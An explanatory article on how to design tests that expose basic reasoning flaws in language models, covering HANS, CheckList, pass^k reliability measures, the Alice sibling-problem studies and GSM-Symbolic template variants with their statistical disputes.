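# Designing tests that catch basic reasoning flaws in AI models

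## Why an average score can hide a basic reasoning flaw

Researchers measure large language models mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, scored by the share a model gets right. Scores have risen quickly, and benchmark writers have responded with harder questions. The strongest models now reach gold-medal level in world programming finals. Yet *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) points out that they still fail at times on tasks such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Some models also answer a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another that means the same. Tests for basic reasoning flaws aim to expose such failures, which an average over thousands of questions can easily hide.

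*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) uses small computer-generated questions about queues, of the following kind. Amy is in front of Bob, Bob is in front of Carl, and Carl is in front of Dan. Is Amy in front of Dan? The answer is yes, because whoever is in front of Bob is also in front of everyone behind Bob, a rule that takes no schooling to understand.

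This question and its correct answer make up one test item. Replacing the names in the question with blanks creates a template, which a program can fill in to produce as many items as a tester wants. Replacing Amy with Farid, or listing the three facts in another order, produces a variant, a version that tests the same skill. Variants of the same question or template form a family. Names and sentence order are superficial features here because they don't affect how to solve the problem. Changing them is an answer-preserving change, an edit that keeps the original answer, or at least the method of reaching it, correct. Writing "Bob is behind Amy" for "Amy is in front of Bob" is also an answer-preserving change. Changing the question to "Is Amy behind Dan?" makes the correct answer no. The original and the new question are a minimal pair, two questions that differ by one small edit that reverses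 the correct answer.

### What counts as a flaw

A model has a basic reasoning flaw if it applies a simple rule unreliably across the questions that the rule settles. This definition covers only the model's behaviour, not what happens inside it. Jiang and Zhai turn it into a strict condition. For each queue, the model must correctly answer the original question and every altered version that has the same answer. This must hold across the whole family of questions, including much longer queues (up to 1,024 people in their main study). No finite test can confirm that a model meets the condition everywhere, but one family of questions can be enough to show that it does not.

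Missing knowledge is a different problem. Someone who doesn't know the word "abaft" will do badly on a question about a queue of ships in which one lies abaft another, but that failure is little evidence of how well they understand order. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, recommends testing any such knowledge directly first and adjusting the scores for it. The question can also supply the knowledge, as Jiang and Zhai did when they invented direction words and spelled out how each related to its opposite. Every model they tried still gave consistent answers across matched versions barely more often than chance would predict, so not knowing the words can't fully explain the inconsistency.

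Some wrong answers are random slips. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so their answers can differ between runs (separate attempts at the same prompt). A slip appears in one run and not the next, while a flaw recurs on the same question or kind of question. In *BrainBench* (2026), which put 100 commonsense questions to eight models, every model always got the same three questions wrong and the same ten right. Random slips don't produce that pattern, but faulty questions can. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warns that when a strong model scores zero over many attempts, the cause is more often a broken task than an incapable model. The distinction between slips and flaws also isn't always clear. A model that slips on one queue question in ten, and almost never on anything else, is using the ordering rule unreliably.

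*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), also distinguishes outright failures from robustness issues, where a model's performance looks adequate until the task is slightly altered. A model that denies that Amy is in front of Dan however the question is worded has failed outright, and any test that includes the question will catch it. A model that answers yes, but switches to no when "Bob is behind Amy" replaces the first fact, gets full marks on a test that contains only the original. The survey's historical cases include studies from 2023 in which minor changes of phrasing sharply lowered the scores of models of that time on puzzles about a person's false beliefs.

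### Why ordinary test batteries miss it

Most benchmarks include each question only once, in one wording. Bean and colleagues note that human exams rarely repeat a question in several phrasings either. But small changes in a prompt can change a language model's answer, so they recommend including such variations in a test. A model that answers a question correctly once may have applied the rule, or the wording may have happened to suit it.

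Comparing average scores on two wordings of the same questions can also miss the flaw. Jiang and Zhai gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini queue questions in matched pairs, and it scored 70.0% on the originals and 72.0% on the equivalent versions. The averages were close even though the model got exactly one version right in about a third of the pairs. Between the original and equivalent versions, 278 answers went from correct to wrong and 314 went from wrong to correct, so the changes nearly cancelled out. Invariance, the share of pairs in which a model gets both versions right or both wrong, captures these changes. Here it was 67.1%. High invariance alone doesn't show that a model reasons well, since a model that always says yes is perfectly invariant but right only half the time on a balanced test.

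A flaw is even harder to see when the score averages over unrelated items. Suppose a test of 1,000 questions contains ten about order. A model that fails all ten loses one percentage point, and nobody looking at the total could tell this from ten errors scattered across history, chemistry and law. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) argued in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* that aggregate scores and the lack of access to the underlying results both limit what anyone can learn about a system. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so most gave little help in judging how uncertain a score was.

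Benchmark writers also tend to drop easy questions, because an item that every model gets right doesn't help rank the models. Anthropic's guide advises that tests of new capability should start with a low pass rate, and that tasks with high pass rates can move into a regression suite, which engineers rerun to check that nothing has got worse. A team that keeps such a suite still checks the easy tasks. But if a team drops them altogether, it is treating a 98% pass rate as proof of mastery, and no one examines the 2% of attempts that failed.

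Contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies in a model's training data, can also inflate a score. A model trained on the queue question and its answer can return "yes" without using the ordering rule. Reusing questions raises this risk, and 42.6% of the benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues reused data from existing benchmarks. New variants of a question lower the risk, although the model may still have been trained on the same template.

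Every score also depends on the model's reasoning effort and the test harness. Reasoning effort, a setting in many current models, controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. When Jiang and Zhai raised it from none to low on GPT-5.4, accuracy on the original queue questions rose from 77.1% to 97.7%. The harness is the software around the model that determines its instructions, tools, memory and limits. In *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, a survey of more than 300 papers, Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) caution that apparent gains in reasoning may come from prompting, document retrieval or the peculiarities of one benchmark. A flaw found at one effort setting in one harness may therefore disappear when either changes.

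### HANS and the word-overlap shortcut

A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on a test without the skill the test is meant to measure. The queue question allows one because Amy is at the head of the queue. The only fact that mentions her puts her in front of somebody, and a model could answer yes from that alone. Jiang and Zhai acknowledge that their questions about the two ends of a queue allow this shortcut. Adding a fifth person, Eve, behind Dan and asking whether Bob is in front of Dan removes it, because the facts then put Bob and Dan each behind one person and in front of another.

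The classic demonstration is *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019), which studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model might get this right by understanding who paid whom, or by following a cruder rule of saying yes whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. The cruder rule fails when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge", which contains the same words but does not imply that the actor paid the judge.

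McCoy and colleagues had reason to suspect that models would learn the crude rule. In MNLI, the standard training set for the task, they counted 2,158 examples that supported the rule and 261 that contradicted it, so following it would give the right answer in 89% of these cases. Even the exceptions were weak evidence against the rule, because 133 of them had a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, and a model could handle those by learning a second crude rule about the word "not".

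To find out, they built a test set called HANS, which targets the word-overlap rule and two narrower versions of it. Under the first of these, a premise implies any unbroken run of its own words, and under the second, it implies any complete clause or phrase within it. For each of the three rules, they wrote five templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 examples from each template. They tested four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, which was among the best models at the time.

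All four models had done well on the ordinary MNLI test, where BERT scored about 84%. On HANS, they were almost always right when the crude rule gave the right answer. When it gave the wrong answer, they mostly scored below 10%, while coin-flipping would have scored 50%. BERT scored 0% on simple swaps, such as whether "The judge called the lawyer" implies "The lawyer called the judge". Averaging the near-perfect half with the near-zero half gives roughly 50%, which looks like guessing. Scoring the halves separately shows that the models were consistently applying the wrong rule.

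A human baseline, the score of a described group of people on the same items under stated conditions, can help show whether the sentences were just hard. McCoy and colleagues collected one on a subset of HANS, where 95 online workers averaged 76% and three linguists averaged 97%. The workers found HANS harder than MNLI, but they were about equally accurate whether the right answer was yes (75%) or no (77%), so the word-overlap rule is unlikely to explain their mistakes.

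Retraining with 30,000 added HANS-like examples, about 8% of the size of the original training set, brought most of the models to high scores on HANS. The exception was a model that ignored word order and so couldn't handle some of the cases. But when McCoy and colleagues held back certain kinds of sentence from the added data, BERT sometimes failed on exactly those. It scored 0% on passive sentences that do imply their hypothesis, probably because most of the passives it had seen did not. It seems to have swapped one shortcut for another. These results come from small 2019 models and don't show how current models handle the same sentences. Testers still use the method, which is to guess the shortcut and then write questions on which it must fail.

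### The three test types of CheckList

Designing HANS required a good guess about one particular shortcut. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) offered a more general procedure called CheckList. It is adapted from software engineering, where testers often check a program's outputs without examining its code. The tester draws up a table with a row for each ability, such as handling negation or the order of events, and a column for each of three types of test.

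A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known answers that all test one behaviour. To test negation, Ribeiro and colleagues used a template to generate sentences like "I didn't love the food" and ran them through Google's commercial service for detecting positive or negative sentiment, which failed on 76.4% of them. The equivalent test for the queue example would ask the plain question with many different names.

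An invariance test alters the input in a way that keeps the correct answer the same, then checks that the model's output doesn't change. Replacing one place name with another in tweets about airlines shouldn't affect their sentiment, but it changed the Google service's output 20.8% of the time. Reshuffling the facts about Amy and Bob is also an invariance test.

In a directional expectation test, the edit should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Adding "You are lame." to the end of a tweet should not make its rating more positive, but adding phrases like this made the service's rating more positive in 34.6% of cases. Changing "in front of" to "behind" in the queue question is an especially clear example, because the correct answer changes from yes to no.

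Invariance and directional tests compare two outputs, so they work even on material without an answer key. But a model that gives the same wrong answer both times will pass an invariance test.

BERT was 91.1% accurate at judging whether two questions from the website Quora were duplicates, but 98% of the time it failed to distinguish template questions such as "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" from the same question with "before 10pm". In a user study, practitioners who had CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs. The models were narrow classifiers from 2019 and 2020, and their failure rates are of historical interest only.

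Most later test designs follow the types that CheckList set out. Collections of questions that people find easy, such as *Humanity's First Exam* and *BrainBench*, are versions of the minimum functionality test. Versions of the invariance test include templates with new names or numbers and reworded or reordered problems, including the queue questions of Jiang and Zhai, who name CheckList as a precedent. Studies of the Alice problem, a one-line puzzle about a girl's brothers and sisters, use a closely related test in which new numbers change the answer but not the method.

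Minimal pairs extend the directional test. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, start from a question that spread online in February 2026 about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. A model might say so because it noticed this, or because it recommends driving whatever the errand. If the errand is instead to buy a gift card at the car wash, walking becomes the better answer, and a model that always recommends driving gets it wrong. Li and colleagues measure this difference with selectivity, which is how often the model picks the demanding action when a hidden constraint requires it, minus how often it picks that action when the constraint is gone. A model that always says "drive" gets a perfect score on the original question but a selectivity of zero.

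### Right once and right every time

Tests that run each task several times need their own measures. The measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, became common in code generation, where automatic checks can pick out a working program and discard the rest. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which tests AI agents that serve simulated shop and airline customers, introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts are correct. This measure suits customer service because the possibility that another attempt would have worked does little for a customer whose refund goes wrong.

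If a model is right with probability p on each attempt, and its errors are independent of one another, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k  and  pass^k = p^k.

A model with 97% accuracy has a 99.9999% chance of getting at least one of four attempts right, but an 88.5% chance (0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97) of getting all four right. Its chance of getting all sixteen of sixteen attempts right is 61%.

In practice no one knows p. A tester makes n runs, of which c are correct, and Yao and colleagues give estimates that count combinations:

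pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)  and  pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero when b is larger than a. The tester works this out for each item and then averages over the items. Say a model answers the queue question correctly in five runs out of six. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six runs, and 5 of those avoid the error, so pass^4 is one third, while pass@4 is 100%. Simply raising 5/6 to the fourth power would give 48%, and that method overstates reliability on average.

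Independence is a useful baseline, though real errors rarely fit it. Two models can both score 97% on 100 questions and fail in different ways. Suppose one has a 3% chance of failing each question on each attempt, while the other always fails the same three questions and never fails the rest. Over sixteen attempts per question, the first is right every time on about 61% of the questions and the second on 97%. The second has the better pass^16, even though only it has the repeatable failures that point to a flaw. Pass^k measures reliability, but a tester has to look at the individual questions to find where the unreliability comes from.

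The published figures fit the second model better. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of the τ-bench shop tasks in a single attempt, and about 25% in all eight of eight attempts. If the tasks had been equally hard and the errors independent, the second figure would have been 2%, so the agent must have been reliable on some tasks and nearly always failed others. The five best models in *Humanity's First Exam* score 96% to 98% on single attempts. They average 85.8% when all sixteen attempts across a family of four prompts must be right, again well above the 61% expected from independent errors at 97% accuracy.

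## One simple problem with its numbers changed: the Alice studies

A model can be nearly always right on some versions of a question and nearly always wrong on others, even when little but the numbers changes. *Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a question about a girl's siblings. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model must work out how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because his sisters are Alice and her M sisters.

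The four researchers, most of them at the AI research group LAION and the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany, made the problem public in May 2024. The title of their preprint described a "complete reasoning breakdown" in the best models of the time. The peer-reviewed version, *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026), makes the narrower claim that models fail to carry a method over from one version of a simple problem to the next. In both versions, the researchers made nearly the same request, for benchmarks that can detect basic deficits existing ones miss, and suggested building them from variants of simple templates.

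### Four variants and three prompts

The main family has four variants: 3 brothers and 6 sisters (answer 7), 4 brothers and 2 sisters (answer 3), 1 brother and 4 sisters (answer 5), and 4 brothers and 1 sister (answer 2).

The team attached one of three instructions to each variant. In the standard prompt, they told the model to solve the problem and give its final answer in a fixed format that a program could read. The thinking prompt added an instruction to think carefully and double-check the path to the solution. The restricted prompt allowed only the final answer, which gave a baseline for performance without written working. If a failure appears under all three prompts, their wording probably didn't cause it.

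The team ran each combination of model, variant and prompt at least 30 times, and 60 times for many of the main comparisons. They estimated the correct-response rate as the share of runs with the right answer. With 60 runs, the standard error of that share is at most about 6.5 percentage points, far too small to explain a gap between almost 0% and almost 100%. They also read responses by hand. Weak models sometimes reached the right number through mistakes that cancelled out, and the team did not count those responses as correct.

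The team ran the models at a low temperature, which probably made the gaps look wider. A low temperature limits how much chance enters the choice of each word. At the team's setting of 0.1, a model that leans 55 to 45 towards one of two possible words picks it about 88% of the time, so a slight change in preference can turn mostly wrong answers into mostly right ones. The team reports that the main pattern held at other settings.

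### Results on models from 2023 and 2024

The clearest case is the June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Under all three prompts, it was wrong almost every time when Alice had 4 sisters and 1 brother, and right almost every time when she had 4 brothers and 1 sister. Its average over the four variants, excluding the restricted prompt, was 48%, far from either result.

The only other models to score above 40% on that average were GPT-4o from May 2024, with 59%, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus from March 2024, with 51%. Both models' scores also differed widely between variants. Most of the rest scored far lower, and Command R+ and Qwen 1.5 72B never gave a correct answer. Nezhurina and colleagues estimate that blind guessing would be right roughly 10% of the time, because the answer is obviously a small number.

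Scores on ordinary benchmarks were poor predictors of success on the Alice problem. Llama 3 70B had a reported score of 93% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems, but solved the Alice problem 5% of the time. Claude 3 Sonnet had a reported score of 92% and solved it 1% of the time.

Adding the sentence "Alice is female" raised the average rates, most noticeably for Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2 72B. The sentence adds no information, because the problem already calls Alice "she". The differences between variants remained.

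Asking the models to be careful didn't reliably help either. In one response to the thinking prompt, Claude 3 Opus reasoned that all of Alice's sisters are also her brother's sisters, concluded that he has the same number as she does, and added that it had double-checked the logic. Each statement before the conclusion is true, but the model never counts Alice as one of her brother's sisters.

### Locating the fault with control questions

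A model might get the Alice problem wrong because it misreads the numbers, adds badly, misunderstands family relations or misses that Alice is a girl. To tell these causes apart, the team wrote three control questions, which they call AIW Light. A control question stays as close as possible to the question the model failed, but requires only part of the work. If the model passes, the fault probably lies in the part the tester removed.

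All three controls keep the opening statement about Alice's brothers and sisters and change what comes after it. The team chose the numbers so that each control had the same correct answers as the original, 7, 3, 5 and 2. A model that often failed to produce the number 5, for example, would have the same trouble with the controls. The table gives the number of brothers, then the number of sisters, for each item.

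| Question | Rule | Answer 7 | Answer 3 | Answer 5 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many sisters does Alice's brother have? (original) | M + 1 | 3, 6 | 4, 2 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 |
| How many brothers does Alice's sister have? | N | 7, 3 | 3, 4 | 5, 2 | 2, 3 |
| How many siblings does Alice have? | N + M | 3, 4 | 1, 2 | 1, 4 | 1, 1 |
| How many girls are there in total? | M + 1 | 3, 6 | 4, 2 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 |

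The question about Alice's sister tests only family relations. The solver must see that Alice and her sister have the same brothers, then report the number given in the text, with no arithmetic. The question about siblings isolates addition, since the solver just adds brothers to sisters and Alice's sex doesn't matter. The question about girls requires the solver to infer from "she" that Alice is a girl and add her to her sisters. It is the closest control because it has the same numbers and the same sum as the original.

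Most models scored close to 100% on all three, and the swings between variants mostly disappeared. The high scorers included Command R+, which had never solved the original, and DBRX Instruct, which had solved it 11% of the time. These models could evidently read the sentence, add small numbers and count Alice as a girl when asked about girls. The girls question reuses the original's numbers, so no pair of numbers was too hard in itself.

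The control for family relations is weaker than it looks, though, because a model can pass it by repeating the number attached to the word "brothers". In the original problem, repeating the number attached to "sisters" gives M, the most common wrong answer. Passing the control therefore doesn't show that a model understands the family relations, much as a model could pass half of HANS by relying on word overlap.

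None of the controls tests whether a model can switch from Alice's perspective to that of her brother, whose sisters include Alice herself. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) attributes the difficulty to this change of perspective. *From Chains to Graphs* (2026), which proposes that models set out their reasoning as a graph of linked steps, works through a sibling problem and uses a separate step to add Alice to her three sisters. A fourth control could test the switch directly by keeping the text and asking whether Alice is one of her brother's sisters. If a model answers yes but still gets the count wrong, it can state the fact but fails to use it when counting.

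NuminaMath-7B won a competition in July 2024 by solving 29 of 50 olympiad-level maths problems, yet it scored close to 0% on all four Alice variants. It did much better on the controls, but its success rate on one of them, the girls question, varied strongly with the numbers. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the model's basic operations were intact, but this variation suggests that at least one, counting Alice among the girls, was not.

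The team also argues that a broken basic operation doesn't explain the failures. All four variants need the same operations, so a model that lacked one should fail on all four about equally, and GPT-4 did not. They infer that the models fail to recognise the same structure in different instances. The results fit that explanation, but they also fit a more specific one, in which the model has learned both the correct method and the copying habit, and the numbers in the problem affect which it uses. Either way, the model applies a simple rule unreliably, which is enough to count as a basic reasoning flaw. The controls narrow down where the model goes wrong, but they don't explain why GPT-4 fails with 4 sisters and not with 1.

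### Wrong answers that agree with one another

The wrong answers were often the same. When Alice had 4 sisters, the most common answer over 60 runs was 4 instead of the correct 5, even from the better models. When she had 1 sister, GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus mostly gave the correct answer, 2.

This matters for majority voting, a common remedy in which the user asks a model the same question many times and keeps the most frequent answer. Voting works when the model is usually right or when its errors are spread over many different answers. Suppose the right answer is 5, and a model answers 5 in 30% of runs and 4 in the other 70%. If the runs are independent, voting over 25 of them lowers the chance of a right answer from 30% to less than 2%. Pass@25 is still above 99.9%, so a tester who reported only that number would miss the flaw.

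The full set of answers is therefore worth keeping, along with the share that were correct. Wrong answers that are mostly M suggest a particular wrong rule, while a spread over every number from 0 to 10 would look more like guessing.

The choice of numbers affects how much testers can learn from the errors. Copying the number of sisters gives a wrong answer in all four variants, as it should. Adding brothers and sisters together, which is also wrong, gives 9, 6, 5 and 5, and 5 is the correct answer for the family with 1 brother and 4 sisters. The models that failed that variant were clearly not adding, but a model that did add would get credit there unless somebody read its working. With 3 brothers and 4 sisters, adding would have given 7, while the correct answer would still have been 5.

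### Half-siblings, and whether the variants are equally hard

The answer M + 1 assumes that all the children have the same parents. If Alice has a half-brother through her father and a half-sister through her mother, those two are not siblings, and the problem has no definite answer. Few readers would interpret the problem that way, and Claude 3 Opus did not in the response above. Still, a test of basic reasoning is safer if its wording rules out this interpretation.

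Nezhurina and colleagues removed the possibility of half-siblings with a version called AIW Friends, which replaces siblings with male and female friends and states that everyone mentioned is friends with everyone else and has no other friends. The answer is again M + 1. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus still did well on some variants and scored close to zero on others, so half-siblings can't be the main explanation. The same happened with AIW Extended, which introduces Alice and Bob as sister and brother and says how many sisters she has and how many brothers he has.

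We can be less sure that changing the numbers leaves the difficulty unchanged. With "Alice is female" added, GPT-4o was right nearly every time when Alice had 1 or 2 sisters and much less often when she had 4 or 6. But she also had more brothers than sisters in the two easier variants, and fewer in the two harder ones. Four variants are too few to separate the effect of the number of sisters from the effect of having more brothers than sisters. Some variants also mention the sisters before the brothers, so the numbers aren't the only thing that changes.

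In one experiment, the team added 60 to every count, so that Alice might have 63 brothers and 66 sisters. If small counts alone made a variant easy, the differences between variants should have shrunk. They remained large, and average rates of correct answers fell for most models. However, adding 60 to both counts leaves the larger one larger, so the balance of brothers and sisters could still matter.

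The researchers say that adults, and arguably even children, can easily solve the problem, but this is a judgement rather than a measured human baseline. Testing people on each variant would show whether they find some harder than others. Unequal difficulty would change the explanation for the swings in the models' scores more than the verdict on their reasoning, because someone who understands the problem with 1 sister can also solve it with 4.

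The bigger limitation is the lack of diversity in the variations, which the team names as a key weakness. Friends and Extended closely resemble the original problem. On GSM-Symbolic, a test with variants of many school maths problems, GPT-4o's results varied far less. The Alice problem shows that these models had a flaw, but not how many other simple questions would have exposed one.

### Harder versions and reasoning models

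AIW+ asks about cousins. In one variant, Alice has one sister and one brother. Her mother's childless sister has 6 nephews and nieces. Her father's brother has 5 nephews and nieces, and 2 sons of his own. How many cousins does Alice's sister have? The 6 on the mother's side include Alice and her two siblings, which leaves 3 cousins. The 5 on the father's side also include those three children, which leaves 2, and the uncle's sons make it 4. The total is 7. In general, if Alice's parents have s children, the aunt has X nephews and nieces, and the uncle has Y nephews and nieces and K children, then

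cousins = (X − s) + (Y − s + K).

GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus all averaged below 20% on AIW+. Part of the difficulty comes from the wording, since the "she" who has a childless sister could grammatically be Alice instead of her mother. But OpenAI's o1-preview scored close to 100% on all six variants, so the intended reading is recoverable.

o1-preview, released in September 2024, was one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Its smaller sibling o1-mini came out on the same day, and OpenAI reported that it beat o1-preview on competition maths. On AIW+, o1-mini scored close to zero. Anyone choosing between them on the competition results would have picked the model that could not count cousins.

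The wider comparison of reasoning models used Friends instead of the original problem and Extended, which might have been in newer models' training data. DeepSeek R1, from January 2025, scored 59%, and o1-mini scored 53%. The same models scored 97% and 90% on MATH-500, a set of much harder problems. Both were clearly better than conventional models, but R1's success rate still depended strongly on the numbers in the problem. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's outputs scored only 0.3%, while a 7-billion-parameter one scored 11%. The larger model's score is odd enough to warrant checking its responses before blaming its reasoning.

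Among the reasoning models, scores varied most on a problem about office colleagues. Alice has 3 male and M female colleagues, and one of the women, Matilda, also belongs to Bob's circle. The question is how many female colleagues Matilda has. Only M changes between variants. o1-preview scored above 80% when M was 1 and below 60% when M was 6. OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025, went from above 90% to below 10%.

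The claim of equal difficulty is doubtful here. If Alice has one female colleague, that colleague must be Matilda, and the solver only has to count Alice and the other woman in Bob's circle. If Alice has six, the solver must first subtract Matilda from the six. The formula is M + 1 in both cases, but the second takes an extra step. o3-mini's collapse is still a failure on a problem that needs only careful counting, but it is weaker evidence of sensitivity to irrelevant changes than the swings on the original problem.

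### What is known about current models

Nezhurina and colleagues tested only systems from 2025 or earlier, so these rates don't show how often the models of late 2026 fail. Song and colleagues still list the problem in their 2026 survey, but the wrong answer they print is Claude 3 Opus's response from the original study. Jiang and Zhai's queue questions are better evidence that uneven answers within a family of questions persisted beyond the models in the Alice studies, since GPT-5-mini gave such answers too.

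A pass on the original wording would now mean little, because the problem has been public since May 2024 and the team has released its prompts and the models' responses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month after the problem, already scored close to 100% on the original but did badly on Extended, and contamination is one possible reason. A tester checking a current model would do better to keep the hidden step and write a new question around it. For example, the tester could ask, "Dana is a woman who shares an office with three men and four other women. How many women does each of those men share the office with?" The answer is five, and a model that forgets to count Dana will say four.

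## Tests generated from templates

The Alice studies varied one problem and a few similar ones, so they could not show how widespread such failures were. A tester can check more widely by turning many questions from an existing benchmark into templates and generating new versions of each. A model should do worse on the new versions if it has memorised the published questions, but not if it understands them. This holds only if the new versions are as easy as the originals, and the main disputes about these tests concern new versions that were harder.

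### Turning a question into a template

The best-known example is *GSM-Symbolic*, in which Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made templates from GSM8K. GSM8K is a set of school-level word problems on which several models did well while failing the Alice problem.

In one GSM8K question, a woman gets out 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She has also bought a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62 toys. How many balls were in the tube? There are 31 + 8 + 9 = 48 other toys, so the answer is 62 − 48 = 14.

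To make this a template, the team marked the parts that could change, such as the woman's name and the number of each toy, and set a range for each number. They required the four kinds of toy to add up to the total. The solution becomes the formula total − (blocks + animals + rings), which a program can calculate for any version. The table shows the original numbers, the ranges and one generated version.

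| Slot | Original | Range | Generated version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building blocks | 31 | 5 to 100 | 71 |
| Stuffed animals | 8 | 5 to 100 | 47 |
| Stacking rings | 9 | 5 to 100 | 30 |
| Total | 62 | 100 to 500 | 238 |
| Bouncy balls (answer) | 14 | 85 to 200 | 90 |

The conditions on the numbers depend on the question. If children share a bag of sweets equally, the number of sweets must be divisible by the number of children, or the answer will include a fraction of a sweet. The generator discards any numbers that break a condition.

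The team then used a program to check that none of the original values remained in the text, that the original values met the conditions, and that the formula gave the original answer. They also read ten random versions of each template. After running the models, they rechecked any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly, since every model tends to get a broken question wrong.

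These checks missed that the template can never produce the question it came from. The original total is 62 and the original answer is 14, but the ranges in the table give every version a three-digit total and at least 85 balls in the tube.

### The spread across 50 sets

GSM-Symbolic has 100 templates with 50 versions each, arranged in 50 sets that each contain one version of every template. The team ran 25 models, all from 2024 or earlier, on all 5,000 questions. Most were small open models, and four were from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini and o1-preview). The team had every model except the two o1 models always choose its most probable next word, so changes in those models' scores between sets came from the questions, not from random word choice.

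Scores varied from set to set. Gemma2-9B scored more than 12 percentage points higher on its best set than on its worst, and Phi-3.5-mini scored about 15 points higher. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign of fragile reasoning, because only names and numbers differed between the sets.

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, replied that any model short of perfection will show such a spread. Suppose a model has an 82% chance of answering each question correctly. Its scores on sets of 100 will then have a standard deviation of

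√(100 × 0.82 × 0.18) ≈ 3.8 points.

Phi-3.5-mini averaged 82.1%, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points. Scores on 50 sets with that standard deviation typically span about 15 points, so the range is not surprising.

Mirzadeh and colleagues answered that a model with real understanding should get every version of a question right, or every version wrong if the question is beyond it, instead of having an 82% chance on each. All 50 sets would then have the same score. The critics are right that the size of the spread adds nothing to what the average already implies, but the mixture of right and wrong answers within a template is still worth explaining.

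Models often answered some versions of a template correctly and others incorrectly. When Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran the test on 20 of the open models in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Phi-3.5-mini did this on 67 of the 100 templates, and Gemma2-27B, the largest model in the rerun, did so on 44. Some of these cases may be isolated arithmetic errors, because a template counts as mixed if a model gets even one of its 51 versions, including the original, wrong and the rest right.

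### Changing names, numbers and steps

Mirzadeh and colleagues also generated versions that changed only the names, including those of foods, places and currencies, or only the numbers. Changing names left the average close to the original score. Changing numbers lowered the average and spread the scores more widely than changing names did, and changing both had the largest effect.

The names-only versions are the easiest part of the study to interpret because the sums stay the same, so harder arithmetic can't explain any new failures. Gemma2-9B still failed some renamed versions of questions it had answered correctly in their original form. As with Jiang and Zhai's queue questions, the average changed little even though individual answers changed.

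In a third experiment, the team removed a clause from each question or added one or two. In one question, a 60-minute phone call is charged at $0.60 a minute, falling to $0.50 after 10 minutes, so it costs $6 + $25 = $31. Removing the price change raises the cost to $36. Adding a second price cut, to $0.30 after 25 minutes, lowers it to $24. Also adding a 25% discount on bills above $10 lowers it to $18. The table gives average scores as percentages.

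| Model | One clause removed | Standard version | One clause added | Two clauses added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.6 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.5 | 91.7 | 81.1 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | 94.4 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 |
| o1-preview | 93.6 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 |

The weaker models' scores fell sharply as clauses were added to the problems, while o1-preview's were unaffected. Mirzadeh and colleagues noted that the decline sped up with more clauses and saw this as evidence of pattern matching. Ivanova and colleagues pointed out that longer problems give a model more chances to make an arithmetic mistake, which would lower its score even if it chose every step correctly.

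Extra chances to make a mistake probably don't explain the whole decline. If each added clause carried the same risk of error, it would multiply the score by the same fraction, but Phi-3.5-mini kept 94% of its score at the first step in the table, 79% at the next and 69% at the last. However, the clauses aren't equally demanding. The discount requires the model to work out the bill, compare it with $10 and take a percentage. Adding a clause also changes how to solve the problem, so this experiment measures how well models handle harder problems more than whether they apply a rule consistently.

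### The dispute over the drop in scores

The claim that attracted the most attention was that models did worse on the new versions than on the originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation, since GSM8K had been public for years. But the comparison used 100 original questions, which may be too few to establish that performance dropped.

The team compared each model's 50 set scores with its original score and found a statistically significant difference for a large majority of the models tested this way. Their test treated the original score as exact. Phi-3.5-mini scored 88.0% on the originals, 5.9 points above its average on the new versions. Because the average of 50 sets is very precise, a 5.9-point difference is highly significant by this test. But the originals are only one set of 100 questions. If they were no easier than the rest, they would behave like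 a 51st set, with about a 1 in 25 chance of scoring that far above the average by luck.

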